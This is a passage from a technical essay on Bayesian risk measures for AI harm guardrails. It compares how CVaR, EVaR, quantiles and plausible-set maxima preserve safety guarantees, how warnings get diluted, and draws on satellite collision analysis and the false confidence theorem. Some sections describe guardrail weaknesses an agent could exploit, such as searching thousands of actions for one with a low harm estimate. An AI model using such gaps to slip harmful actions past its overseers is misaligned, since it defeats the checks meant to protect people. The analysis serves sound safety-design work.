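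In *Robust risk measures*, Righi and Targino (2026) propose giving up homogeneity to be less conservative. They argue that taking the worst case over an uncertainty set ignores more plausible possibilities and makes the result too sensitive to the size of the set. They instead average over the set, giving more weight to points near its centre. Their sets contain payoffs close to the original payoff rather than reweightings of hypotheses. The equivalent for a guardrail would be to allow for errors in the harm predictions.

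Suppose that two equally probable hypotheses both predict 0.30, and that each prediction could be 0.10 too high or too low. CVaR at β = 0.5 is the higher of the two predictions. The four combinations of errors give 0.40 three times and 0.20 once, so the average is 0.35, compared with a worst case of 0.40. Reweighting the hypotheses could not produce 0.35, because both predict 0.30. If both predictions were halved to 0.15 and the errors stayed the same size, the average would be 0.20 instead of 0.175 (half of 0.35), so homogeneity fails. In one of Righi and Targino's numerical examples, the averaged measure grew less than proportionally with the size of the set, whereas the worst case grew linearly.

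The method must start from a cautious rule. Righi and Targino show that if the original measure is linear, as the posterior average is, symmetrical errors cancel out and the estimate does not change. Averaging over a set of reweighted posteriors would not add much protection either, because an average of weighted averages is itself a weighted average, so E could still contribute no more than its average weight in the set.

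## Which guarantees each rule keeps

A coherent rule can still badly underestimate harm, as the plausible-set maximum does at α = 1 if E is true, because the coherence axioms only constrain how a rule's estimates relate to one another. A safety guarantee has to relate an estimate to the true hypothesis's prediction.

Such a guarantee can take three forms. An all-times guarantee fixes one true hypothesis and limits the chance that the estimate is ever too low for any action, however much data arrives. A prior-average guarantee limits the chance that the estimate is too low in a single check, averaged over the hypotheses that might be true. A large-sample guarantee gives the value that the chance of too low an estimate in a single check approaches as data accumulate.

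### The lone-warning test

Bengio and colleagues prove their all-times guarantee for the plausible-set maximum, but the same lower bound on the true hypothesis's weight also yields one for several other rules. Suppose the true hypothesis has posterior weight w and predicts harm with probability h. Now lower every other hypothesis's prediction to zero. If the rule is monotone, this cannot raise the estimate. If it is also positively homogeneous, the new estimate is h times its estimate for a lone warning, meaning an action for which the true hypothesis predicts certain harm and all the others predict none. Therefore

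estimate ≥ s(w) × h

where s(w) is the rule's estimate for a lone warning from a hypothesis of weight w. If s(w) = 1, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. If s(w) is less than 1, the lone warning itself is a case where the estimate is too low.

For the posterior quantile, s(w) is 1 if w is greater than β and 0 otherwise. For CVaR, s(w) is w/β, capped at 1, so CVaR covers the truth whenever w is at least β. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) covers the truth under the same condition, because shifting all the weight to the true hypothesis moves a distance of ln(1/w), which is within the limit of ln(1/β) when w is at least β.

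With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. So all three rules have the all-times guarantee if

β < δ × (prior weight of the true hypothesis)

This is the condition that α must meet for the plausible set. With a prior weight of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, β must be below 0.01. At that level, the quantile and CVaR are both 0.90 for the action in the table. With the same prior weight, a tail mass of 0.05 guarantees only a failure probability just above 25 per cent. The feasibility bound of 0.25 used in cancer trials could not guarantee a failure probability of 25 per cent or less under any prior.

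The guarantee holds for every action at once, because the lower bound on the hypothesis's weight does not depend on the action. It therefore still holds when an agent searches thousands of actions for one with a low estimate, or has information that the guardrail lacks.

The posterior average, the Wang transform and the expected maximum of K samples all fail the test unless the true hypothesis has all the weight, because s(w) is otherwise below 1. Mixing CVaR with the average, as Javed and colleagues do, also loses the full guarantee, however small β is.

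### Why the maximum is the cheapest full guarantee

An intermediate rule cannot give lower estimates than the worst case over a set of hypotheses and still keep the all-times guarantee for every member of the set. If the rule must not underestimate harm whichever member is true, its estimate must be at least as high as every member's prediction, because the true member is unknown. The maximum over the set is the lowest estimate that meets this requirement, so a rule can go lower only by giving up full protection against some member.

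At β = 0.04, for example, CVaR fully protects against any hypothesis with a weight of at least 0.04 (A, B, C and D). The highest of their predictions is 0.40, but CVaR is 0.525. The extra 0.125 gives partial protection against E, whose weight is below 0.04. A designer who only wants the full guarantee would do better to take the maximum over a carefully chosen set of hypotheses.

A better set than the plausible set for this purpose comes from comparing each hypothesis's posterior weight with its own prior weight, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) do in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*. The lower bound on the true hypothesis's weight already has this form, so the designer can keep every hypothesis that still has at least δ times its prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis will then always be in the set. Its prior weight must be above zero,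 but the designer no longer needs a lower limit on it.

Suppose the five hypotheses in the example began with these prior weights:

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Posterior weight | 0.05 × prior weight | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.010 | Yes |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.010 | Yes |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.010 | Yes |
| D | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.005 | Yes |
| E | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.015 | No |

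The maximum over this set is 0.40. To get the same guarantee from the plausible set, the designer would have to allow for D being true and set α below 0.005. E would then be in the set too, and the estimate would be 0.90. The data have cut E's weight by a factor of 30, which is strong evidence against it, but the plausible set would include E just as it would any other hypothesis with a weight of 0.01.

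Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* against reading such a set as a credible region, a set that holds a chosen share of the posterior. The set's posterior share typically differs from 1 − δ, but it is never smaller. Each excluded hypothesis has a posterior weight less than δ times its prior weight, and the prior weights sum to one, so the excluded hypotheses together hold less than δ of the posterior. The maximum over the set is therefore never below the posterior quantile at β = δ.

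### When the true hypothesis is too light

With a more convenient β, the true hypothesis may have too little weight for full protection. The lone-warning test then gives the fraction of the true harm probability that each rule is still certain to report:

| Rule | w = 0.04 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior quantile, β = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior average | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
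| Wang transform, η = 1 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Expected maximum of 20 samples | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| CVaR, β = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| EVaR, β = 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The quantile loses all its protection at once when w falls to β, so in this respect it is worse than the average. CVaR loses protection gradually. EVaR is still guaranteed to be over half of the true probability when the true hypothesis has a weight of one in a thousand, but it gives false hypotheses the same influence. If a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million predicts certain harm, EVaR at β = 0.05 is at least 0.26, enough to block an action at a threshold of 0.2.

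A designer can make up for partial protection with a lower threshold. Suppose the guardrail must never approve an action with a true harm probability above 0.2, and the true hypothesis has a weight of at least 0.01. The average needs a threshold of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, and CVaR at β = 0.05 needs (0.01 / 0.05) × 0.2 = 0.04. With these thresholds, both rules would block the action in the table, but CVaR would be more lenient when the hypotheses agree. No threshold above zero gives the quantile this guarantee, because its estimate may be zero.

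### Averages over the prior

The prior-average guarantee is much easier to get. Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the prior weights, and then generates the data. Given those data, each hypothesis's probability of being the true one is its posterior weight. By the definition of the quantile, the hypotheses that give harm a probability above it have a combined posterior weight of at most β. So the true probability of harm exceeds the quantile with probability at most β.

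This is a one-sided version of what *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* calls the average coverage theorem. An interval that encloses a given share of the posterior contains the true value with the same frequency, averaged over the prior. The designer can set β to the acceptable failure probability, and no hypothesis needs a minimum prior weight.

CVaR has the same guarantee because it is never below the quantile. It can also be used to calculate how far the true prediction exceeds the quantile on average. This average, counting zero when the prediction does not exceed the quantile, is β times the gap between CVaR and the quantile. At β = 0.05 in the running example, it is 0.05 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.0225.

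The posterior average has no such limit on how often it is too low. In the example, the chance that it is too low is 0.15, the combined weight of C, D and E. If one hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 predicted no harm and all the others predicted 0.50, the average would be 0.495 and the chance would be 0.99, though the estimate would be too low by only 0.005.

A rule with a small average failure rate can still fail every time if one particular hypothesis is true. Suppose the prior gives 0.96 to a hypothesis under which an action is harmless and 0.04 to one under which it causes harm with probability 0.90, and the data so far cannot distinguish them. At β = 0.05 the quantile is zero, which is always too low if the second hypothesis is true but correct otherwise, so the average failure rate is 4 per cent. Failure under the second hypothesis is an example of false confidence, a high posterior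 probability for a false claim. CVaR at the same β is 0.72, which is still too low but would trigger most guardrails.

*On frequentist coverage of Bayesian credible sets for estimation of the mean* (2020) gives a similar example. Its prior for an unknown mean puts some weight on exactly zero and spreads the rest over values at least a certain distance from zero. The credible set always contains the true mean when it is zero, but never when it is nonzero and closer to zero than that distance. When the true mean is farther away, increasing the prior weight on zero makes the set contain it less often.

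The guarantee also applies to only one check at a time. Suppose there are 25 actions and 25 equally probable hypotheses, each of which predicts certain harm from a different action and none from the rest. At β = 0.05, every action's quantile is zero, because only one hypothesis, with probability 0.04, predicts harm from it. The guardrail therefore approves all 25 actions. Each approval has a 4 per cent chance of being a mistake, but one of the 25 is certain to be. An agent that knew the true hypothesis could pick the harmful action straight away. With β below 0.04, every quantile would be 1 and the guardrail would block all the actions.

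Averaging over actions can also hide failures. In one simulation by Bengio and colleagues, the agent chose actions uniformly at random and the prior gave equal weight to 1,024 reward vectors, so their bound gave no guarantee once α exceeded 1/1,024. For larger α, the plausible-set maximum still overestimated harm much more often than the bound required. But among actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, it usually underestimated harm when α was large, so the good overall rate came from the less dangerous actions.

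### Large samples

In the setting that Wu and colleagues study, the posterior is approximately normal with standard deviation σ/√n when the number of observations, n, is large. For a fixed action, the posterior average varies around the true value across datasets with the same standard deviation. A rule that adds k standard deviations to the average therefore gives too low an estimate only when the average falls more than k standard deviations below the true value. The chance that the estimate is high enough approaches Φ(k) as n grows, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function.

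| Rule | Margin (k) | Chance that the estimate is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0 | 50% |
| Average plus a multiple of the variance | 0 | 50% |
| Wang transform, η = 1 | 1.00 | 84% |
| Expected maximum of 10 samples | 1.54 | 94% |
| Posterior quantile, β = 0.05 | 1.64 | 95% |
| CVaR, β = 0.05 | 2.06 | 98% |
| EVaR, β = 0.05 | 2.45 | 99% |

Wu and colleagues prove the limits behind the figures for the average, the average plus a multiple of the variance, the quantile and CVaR. The other three figures come from applying the same approximation to rules that Wu and colleagues do not cover. For CVaR, k is φ(1.64)/0.05, where φ is the height of the normal curve. Adding a multiple of the variance doesn't help in the limit because the variance shrinks like 1/n, while the error in the average shrinks only like 1/√n. A tail mass of about 0.125 is enough for CVaR to match the quantile's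 95 per cent.

With plenty of data, the average still underestimates harm about 50 per cent of the time, but the underestimates are small, so they matter mainly for actions whose true harm probability is close to the threshold.

The proofs require independent observations, a smooth family of models, finitely many parameters confined to a closed, bounded region, and an expected loss that varies smoothly near the parameters' true values. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns violates the independence assumption. The posterior also needs more data to become approximately normal when harm is rare. If the data record only whether harm occurred, and its true probability is one in 10,000, the posterior will not look normal until there are tens of thousands of observations.

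Selection also weakens this guarantee. Wu and colleagues also derive a limit for the lowest estimate among many actions. The limit depends on how many actions are tied for the lowest true value. If 20 actions are equally harmful and their errors are independent, then at β = 0.05 the lowest of the 20 quantiles is high enough only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), and the lowest CVaR about 67 per cent.

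None of these percentages applies to a finite list of distinct hypotheses. With such a list and independent data, the true hypothesis's weight approaches one, and every rule's estimate converges on the true probability. For any β below one half, the quantile equals the true probability once the other hypotheses' combined weight is at most β.

### A continuum of hypotheses

If the hypotheses form a continuum, such as all possible values of an unknown rate, no single value has any weight. The lower bound of δ times the prior weight is then zero, and no positive β meets the condition for the all-times guarantee. The quantile and CVaR can still be computed, but with a fixed β they will eventually fail. For example, when the unknown is the mean of normally distributed observations, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the posterior average will eventually fall any given number of standard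 deviations below the truth, so a fixed margin of 1.64 or 2.06 standard deviations is certain to be too small at some point.

The comparison of posterior with prior still works, because probability densities can replace the weights. Kirschner and colleagues apply it to linear regression with normal noise. The simplest case has one unknown mean, noise and prior of variance 1, and a true value at the centre of the prior. In that case, their formula at δ = 0.05 gives a margin of about 3.3 posterior standard deviations after 100 observations and 3.9 after 10,000. To match these margins, a quantile would need a β of about 0.0006 after 100 observations and 0.00005 after 10,000. Protection at all times therefore requires about twice the margin of a quantile at β = 0.05, and the multiple has to grow slowly with the data.

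In richer hypothesis spaces, even the large-sample guarantee can fail. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) studies how to reconstruct an unknown function from noisy, indirect measurements. If the prior assumes the function is smoother than it is, the credible sets have "disastrous frequentist coverage". If the prior assumes it is rougher, they almost always contain the truth but are very conservative. More data do not remove the problem, and a designer who does not know how smooth the function is cannot tell which case applies. This is discouraging for guardrails that use large neural networks, because their hypotheses would form a very rich space.

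### When every hypothesis is false

All the guarantees so far require the prior to give the true hypothesis some weight. Otherwise, the posterior may never converge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two biased coins, with equal and opposite biases. As the tosses continue, the posterior probability of each biased coin comes arbitrarily close to both zero and one, infinitely often.

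Suppose one hypothesis has the coin biased 60 per cent towards heads and predicts harm with probability 0.90, while the other has it biased 60 per cent towards tails and predicts harm with probability 0.01. Each toss changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 1.5. If there have been 20 more heads than tails, CVaR at β = 0.05 is 0.90. If there have been 20 more tails, it is 0.015. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, a surplus of at least 20 one way or the other is slightly more likely than not, so the guardrail's result depends on chance.

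More often, one false hypothesis fits better than the rest. With independent observations, the posterior weight then concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler distance. This distance measures how well a hypothesis predicts the observations, and the closest hypothesis may still be badly wrong about harm. If it is, the average, the quantile and CVaR will all share its error.

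The all-times guarantee can hold despite some errors. Its proof requires one hypothesis on the list to give the observations their true probabilities and to predict at least as much harm as there really is, so that hypothesis may exaggerate the harm. Small errors in the probabilities of the observations are more serious because they accumulate. If the best hypothesis gives the data at least a fraction c of their true probability, the lower bound on its weight is multiplied by c. A hypothesis that gives each observation 1 per cent too little probability has c = 0.99ⁿ after n observations, which is below 0.007 when n = 500.

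Kirschner and colleagues relax the requirement for a true hypothesis in some cases, including when the set of models contains every mixture of its members. They also discuss tempering, which raises the probability each hypothesis assigns to the data to a power below one so that the weights shift more slowly. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem finding bounds that need only partial explanations of the data. With such bounds, a designer would not need a single hypothesis that describes the whole world correctly.

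### Approximate posteriors

A real guardrail will have only approximate weights. If the approximation understates the true hypothesis's weight by at most a factor of ten, dividing β by ten restores the all-times guarantee. But a neural network may give the true hypothesis no weight, and then no positive β is small enough. An approximation can also break the prior-average guarantee, because the hypotheses above the approximate quantile may hold more than β of the exact posterior.

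The guarantee for a maximum over a set is easier to keep. Kirschner and colleagues show that the designer can build the set without an exact posterior by testing each hypothesis against a forecaster, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of each observation before it arrives. At δ = 0.05, the designer drops a hypothesis whenever the forecaster's probability for all the data so far is more than 20 times the hypothesis's own. The true hypothesis has at most a one in twenty chance of ever being dropped, however bad the forecaster is. With a poor forecaster, the test eliminates fewer false hypotheses, so the set and its maximum are larger than necessary.

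The same principle applies to variational inference, a common way to approximate posteriors. It gives a lower bound on the probability that all the hypotheses together assign to the data. Using this bound instead of the exact value makes the test more lenient, so the true hypothesis is at least as likely to stay in the set. If the bound is 20 times too low, the set at δ = 0.05 is as large as the exact set at δ = 0.0025.

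The designer must still calculate exactly how probable each hypothesis makes the data and find the highest harm prediction in the set. A search that misses the hypothesis with that prediction can return an estimate below the true probability of harm, even when the true hypothesis is in the set.

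## How a warning gets diluted

An all-times guarantee depends on the weight of the true hypothesis. When data count against a hypothesis, it should lose weight, and any warning based on it should weaken. A warning is diluted when the estimated harm falls although nobody has learned that the action is safer. This can happen when the designers add harmless hypotheses to the list or split the alarming hypothesis into variants, or when the data get worse.

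### Added harmless hypotheses

Suppose that hypotheses with a combined weight of w predict harm with probability h, and the rest predict none. As in the lone-warning test, the estimate is then h times a number that depends on w. With a distortion function g, that number is g(w), so the curve of g shows how fast a warning fades as harmless hypotheses take weight from it. With h = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the rules compare as follows:

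| Rule | w = 0.10 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.001 | Weight at which the estimate reaches 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0.22 |
| Posterior quantile | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | just above 0.05 |
| CVaR | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Expected maximum of 20 samples | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| EVaR | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.00000013 |
| Overall maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | any |

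If CVaR replaces the average, a warning can be diluted 20 times as much before it drops below the threshold. Once w is below β, however, CVaR shrinks in proportion to w, just as the average does. For hypotheses with very little weight, the estimate depends on how steep g is near zero. The slope there is 1 for the average and 20 for both CVaR and the maximum of 20 samples. The Wang transform's curve is infinitely steep at zero, so its estimate shrinks more slowly. With η = 1, cutting w from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the estimate by a factor of five instead of ten.

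The plausible-set maximum is not in the table because it depends on how the harmless weight is distributed. If the designers add a thousand harmless hypotheses to the running example, and these share 90 per cent of the posterior equally, each has a weight of 0.0009 and the original five shrink to a tenth of their weights. The average falls from 0.033 to 0.0033, and CVaR at β = 0.05 falls from 0.50 to 0.065. The plausible-set maximum at α = 0.02 stays at 0.40. D's weight falls to 0.004, but the hypotheses above it shrink in the same proportion, and the new ones are not counted in its running total because they are all lighter than D. If a single harmless hypothesis held the same 90 per cent, the set would contain only that hypothesis, A and B, and the maximum would be 0.01.

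Whether this is dilution depends on how the new hypotheses got their weight. They may have predicted the data much better than the original five, which would be a good reason to doubt D. Or they may have fitted the data no better on average, and hold 90 per cent of the posterior only because the designers gave them 90 per cent of the prior. The posterior weights are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only posterior weights can treat them differently.

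The maximum over every hypothesis that still has at least δ times its prior weight depends on whether the new hypotheses got their weight from the prior or from the evidence. In the original example, D has a prior weight of 0.10 and a posterior weight of 0.04, a ratio of 0.4. If the new hypotheses take 90 per cent of both the prior and the posterior, D's prior and posterior weights both shrink to a tenth, so the ratio is still 0.4 and D stays in the set. If they start with 10 per cent of the prior and rise to 90 per cent of the posterior, D's ratio falls to 0.004/0.09, or about 0.044, and D drops out at δ = 0.05.

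### Splitting a hypothesis

Now suppose the designers keep the original list but describe D in more detail, as ten equally probable variants. Each variant has a weight of 0.004 and predicts harm with probability 0.40. The evidence about the action has not changed, but at α = 0.02 the plausible-set maximum drops from 0.40 to 0.05, because no single variant has enough weight to be in the set. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would now approve the action.

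The average, the quantile, CVaR and every other law-invariant rule give the same estimates as before, because the ten variants together still put a weight of 0.04 on a prediction of 0.40. At β = 0.02, the quantile is still 0.40 and CVaR is still 0.65.

Splitting a harmless hypothesis has the opposite effect on the plausible set. If the designers divide A into a hundred variants of weight 0.006, the running totals for the other hypotheses shrink. E's ratio increases from 0.010 to 0.025, so E enters the set at α = 0.02 and the maximum rises to 0.90. None of A's variants remains in the set, although one of them is true with probability 0.60.

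Designers can split hypotheses by accident. In the simulations by Bengio and colleagues, each hypothesis is a vector of numbers that determines the rewards, and several vectors may imply the same rewards. Their bound for the plausible set allows for these duplicates. With neural networks, duplicates would be very common, because rearranging a network's internal units changes its parameters but not its output.

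A defender of the plausible set can reply that the split also changed the condition for the guarantee. D had a prior weight of 0.10, so α = 0.02 covered it at a failure probability just above 20 per cent. After the split, the truth is one variant with a prior weight of 0.01, so α has to fall to 0.002 to give the same protection. That change brings all ten variants back into the set.

The reply is correct, and the theorem still holds. But the designers must then keep track of how finely they have divided every hypothesis that might be true, and the lower α applies to the whole list. At α = 0.002, E is in the set too, and the estimate is 0.90. No value of α can now give 0.40, because E has more weight than any of D's variants and so enters the set before them as α falls.

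The comparison with the prior also avoids this problem. Each variant has a tenth of D's prior weight and a tenth of D's posterior weight, so the ratio is still 0.4. At δ = 0.05, the maximum is 0.40 both before and after the split.

Law-invariant rules are unaffected by splitting a hypothesis only if its total prior weight stays the same. If designers gave every hypothesis on their list an equal prior, describing A in a hundred versions would increase its share, and the warnings from D and E would count for less, just as they do when someone adds harmless hypotheses.

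### Satellites and poor tracking data

Satellite operators have seen poor data dilute a warning. When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, an event called a conjunction, the operator has to decide whether to move a satellite out of the way. Operators usually base this decision on a collision probability calculated from tracking data. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines the strange fact that less accurate tracking can lower this probability.

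Analysts usually reduce the encounter to two dimensions. Suppose the objects collide if their centres come within R = 10 metres of each other, and their closest approach, estimated from tracking data, is 200 metres. Let S be the standard deviation of the error in each direction. If the prior treats all positions as equally likely, the posterior is a bell-shaped hill centred on the estimate, and the collision probability is the volume of the hill above the disc of radius R in which the objects collide.

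| Tracking error (S) | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| 20 m | practically 0 |
| 50 m | 0.000007 |
| 141 m | 0.0009 |
| 500 m | 0.00018 |
| 2,000 m | 0.000012 |

At first, a larger error widens the hill until it reaches the disc, and the collision probability rises. Beyond 141 metres (200 divided by √2), in what engineers call the dilution region, a larger error mostly flattens the hill, and the disc's share shrinks. With an error of 2,000 metres, the operator knows almost nothing about where the objects will pass, yet the computed probability of safety is 99.999 per cent.

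The ratio S/R determines the maximum computed collision probability. Balch and colleagues calculate that at a ratio of 10 the computed probability of safety is at least 99.5 per cent, even if the data point to a direct hit. They also calculate that an operator who acts when the collision probability exceeds 0.00044, a threshold used by NASA, would detect 91.2 per cent of real collision courses at a ratio of 10 and 64.8 per cent at a ratio of 20. Above a ratio of about 33.7 the operator would detect none, because the computed probability can no longer reach the threshold.

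None of the law-invariant rules solves this problem. Choosing a different one only changes how poor the data must be before every collision goes undetected. A hypothesis here is a possible relative position, and its harm prediction is 1 inside the disc and 0 outside. The estimate therefore depends only on the average, p, as it does when a risk measure is applied to a yes-or-no outcome. CVaR is again p/β, so with β = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.2 it would trigger a manoeuvre only when p is above 0.01, which cannot happen once S/R exceeds about 7. With the same settings, EVaR would trigger one whenever p is above roughly 0.000000026, which cannot happen once S/R exceeds about 4,400.

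As a remedy, Balch and colleagues propose using the uncertainty differently. The operator draws an ellipsoid around the estimated position of each object, extending four standard deviations in every direction, and acts if the two overlap. Each ellipsoid fails to contain the object's true position 0.113 per cent of the time. If the objects are going to collide and the ellipsoids do not overlap, at least one ellipsoid must not contain its object. So at most 0.227 per cent of collision courses go undetected, however poor the tracking is, provided the analysts know how large the tracking errors are and allow for the size of the objects. Worse tracking makes the ellipsoids larger, so they overlap more often.

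For a guardrail, the equivalent is a maximum over a credible region. In the satellite problem, the region consists of the relative positions closest to the estimate. The maximum is 1 if the region touches the collision disc and 0 otherwise. For a given estimate, poorer data enlarge the region, so they can raise the maximum from 0 to 1 but cannot lower it.

The designers have to choose the region's shape without looking at the harm predictions. When p is less than 0.05, the positions outside the disc hold more than 95 per cent of the posterior, so they form a 95 per cent credible region, and the maximum predicted harm over them is 0. The posterior quantile has the same defect, because it equals the lowest maximum among all sets of hypotheses that hold at least 1 − β of the posterior.

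### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace dilution to a general property of posterior probabilities, which they call the false confidence theorem. Whatever the true value of an unknown quantity that can vary continuously, there is some false claim about it to which the posterior will give a probability of at least 99 per cent in at least 95 per cent of datasets. The same holds for other high percentages.

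The proof considers a region around the true value and the false claim that the true value lies outside it. As long as the posterior density is bounded, shrinking the region makes its posterior probability as small as we like, so the probability of the false claim approaches one.

One objection to the theorem is that nobody could choose the region without already knowing the truth. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside that circle, so the result isn't paradoxical. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of an alternative approach to inference, accepts that the theorem covers some trivial claims but maintains that many innocuous-looking ones are affected too. The satellite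 problem supports the review's position, because the collision disc depends on the objects' sizes and not on the true position. The disc becomes small relative to the posterior because the tracking is bad.

The theorem does not identify which claims are at risk. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) gives a partial answer. Roughly, they are claims that the truth lies outside a convex region, meaning a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex, so "no collision" has this form. "This action is harmless" would have it too if harm occurs only when several quantities fall within narrow ranges at once. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) finds that the more extreme examples involve a nonlinear function that reduces several parameters to one number and gives the same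 result for different parameter values. The distance between two satellites is such a function, and so, in general, is a harm prediction computed from the parameters of a large model.

The theorem does not apply as stated to a finite list of hypotheses, because the true hypothesis has some weight w and a false claim cannot have a probability above 1 − w. But if w is 0.001, a false claim can still have a posterior probability of 99.9 per cent.

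### Replies to the theorem

A common Bayesian reply is that the low probability is correct. The argument in the LessWrong discussion is that collisions are rare for any given pair of satellites, so someone who knows nothing about a pair should think a collision unlikely, and predicting one takes evidence. If the prior is right, about one in 80,000 encounters with a computed probability of 0.000012 will end in a collision. The detection rates that Balch and colleagues calculated do not contradict this, because they apply to encounters that will end in a collision, while the Bayesian figure averages over all encounters that look the same to the operator.

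This defence holds only if the computed probabilities match real frequencies, and they may not. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up collision probabilities may not give the long-run number of collisions, because the calculation relies on a questionable hidden assumption.

The flat prior spreads its weight over an unlimited area. Replacing it with a reference prior, a less naive alternative that statisticians have developed for estimating distances, reduces the dilution but does not eliminate it. *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) compares the two in a case where the estimated distance is 1 and the objects collide if the true distance is no more than 2. When the tracking error is 1, the flat prior gives a collision probability of 0.731 and the reference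 prior gives 0.891. When the error is 100, they give 0.000 and 0.016.

The statistician Michael Evans offers a different defence of Bayesian methods in *Review of Martin, Ryan (2019) False confidence, non-additive beliefs*. He argues that a posterior probability measures belief, while evidence is the change from prior to posterior. Suppose that before any tracking the relative position could have been anywhere in a square 20 kilometres wide. The prior probability of a collision is then about 0.0000008. With a tracking error of 2,000 metres, the posterior probability in the example is 0.000012, which is 16 times higher. A collision is still very unlikely, but the data are evidence for it, and an operator who looked only at the posterior would miss that evidence.

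Evans also recommends calculating in advance how often the data would mislead, for example by giving evidence against a hypothesis that is true. A guardrail's designers could similarly calculate how often data of a given quality would lead to a block if a particular dangerous hypothesis were true. For the satellite operator with NASA's threshold and a ratio of 20, this is the 64.8 per cent given above.

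Comparing the posterior with the prior at each position separately gives a rule much like the one based on overlapping ellipsoids. With the 20-kilometre square, S = 500 metres and δ = 0.05, the positions whose posterior density is at least δ times their prior density form a disc around the estimate with a radius of 4.1 standard deviations. The estimated miss distance of 200 metres is 0.4 standard deviations, so the disc includes collision positions and the maximum over it is 1.

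Other critics agree that the posterior is misleading here but propose a different remedy. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) calculate how often the tracking data would show a distance at least as large as the one observed if the true distance were exactly R, the distance below which the satellites collide. They use this frequency as the confidence in a collision. They simulated 100,000 datasets at each level of noise, with R set to 2.00 and a true distance of 1.99, so the satellites were just on a collision course. As the noise increased, the posterior probability of safety rose, whereas their method wrongly gave safety more than 95 per cent confidence in only 5 per cent of datasets. In one example with an estimated distance of 5.00 and an error of 2.50, the posterior probability of a collision is just under 0.05, while their method gives 0.222.

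In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) object that this works only for claims that a quantity is above or below some value. If the true distance is 2, the method tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5. They admit that a satellite operator doesn't need to assess such claims. A guardrail might need to, because each proposed action has its own set of hypotheses that predict harm, and these need not all fall on the same side of some value of a single quantity.

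Their own method calculates support for a claim as 1 minus the plausibility of the most plausible value that contradicts it. Under ordinary probability, many safe positions can together reduce the collision probability to almost nothing. Under their method, adding safe positions does not lower the plausibility of the most plausible collision position.

The 2025 paper on confidence distributions argues that the concern about false confidence is somewhat exaggerated and identifies a drawback of this method. When the true distance is exactly R, support for the claim that a collision will occur is zero half the time, so an operator who waited for positive support would miss half of these collisions. A guardrail could avoid this error by requiring support for safety before it approves an action, instead of support for danger before it blocks one, but it would then block more harmless actions.

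### What satellite operators do

Operators still rely mainly on the collision probability. NASA's *Appendix N. Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) makes it the measure for compliance with the agency's requirements and notes that the industry uses it widely. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman acknowledge that it can produce a false sense of safety when positions are very uncertain, but conclude that operators deciding whether to manoeuvre should treat a probability from the dilution region like any other. Operators start by assuming that no collision will happen, and they want evidence before they act. According to Cunen and colleagues, experienced assessors use a high probability to identify dangerous conjunctions but do not take a low one as a guarantee of safety.

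Researchers have proposed several replacements for the probability of collision. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, complain that many of these proposals present a theory without addressing the practical questions of adopting it. *Treatment of epistemic uncertainty in conjunction analysis* (2024), co-written by staff of the European and French space agencies, instead classifies conjunctions by how much confidence the data justify in the collision probability.

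Satcat, a software service for satellite operators, reports a second collision probability for conjunctions in the dilution region. Satcat's *Pc Dilution* defines it as the maximum that results from scaling the tracking uncertainty up or down. In the example with an estimated distance of 200 metres and an error of 2,000 metres, the maximum is 0.0009, compared with the original probability of 0.000012. Satcat advises operators to consider a manoeuvre if the maximum exceeds a threshold such as 0.0001, and suggests requesting more tracking to reduce the uncertainty.

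The maximum collision probability prevents dilution for a given estimate, but it does not make up for bad tracking. In the example, it exceeds the threshold of 0.0001 only if the estimated distance is below about 607 metres. With a tracking error of 2,000 metres, the estimate would be that short for only 4.5 per cent of the pairs heading for a direct hit. The ordinary collision probability would never reach the threshold, whereas the four-sigma ellipsoids would overlap in nearly every case.

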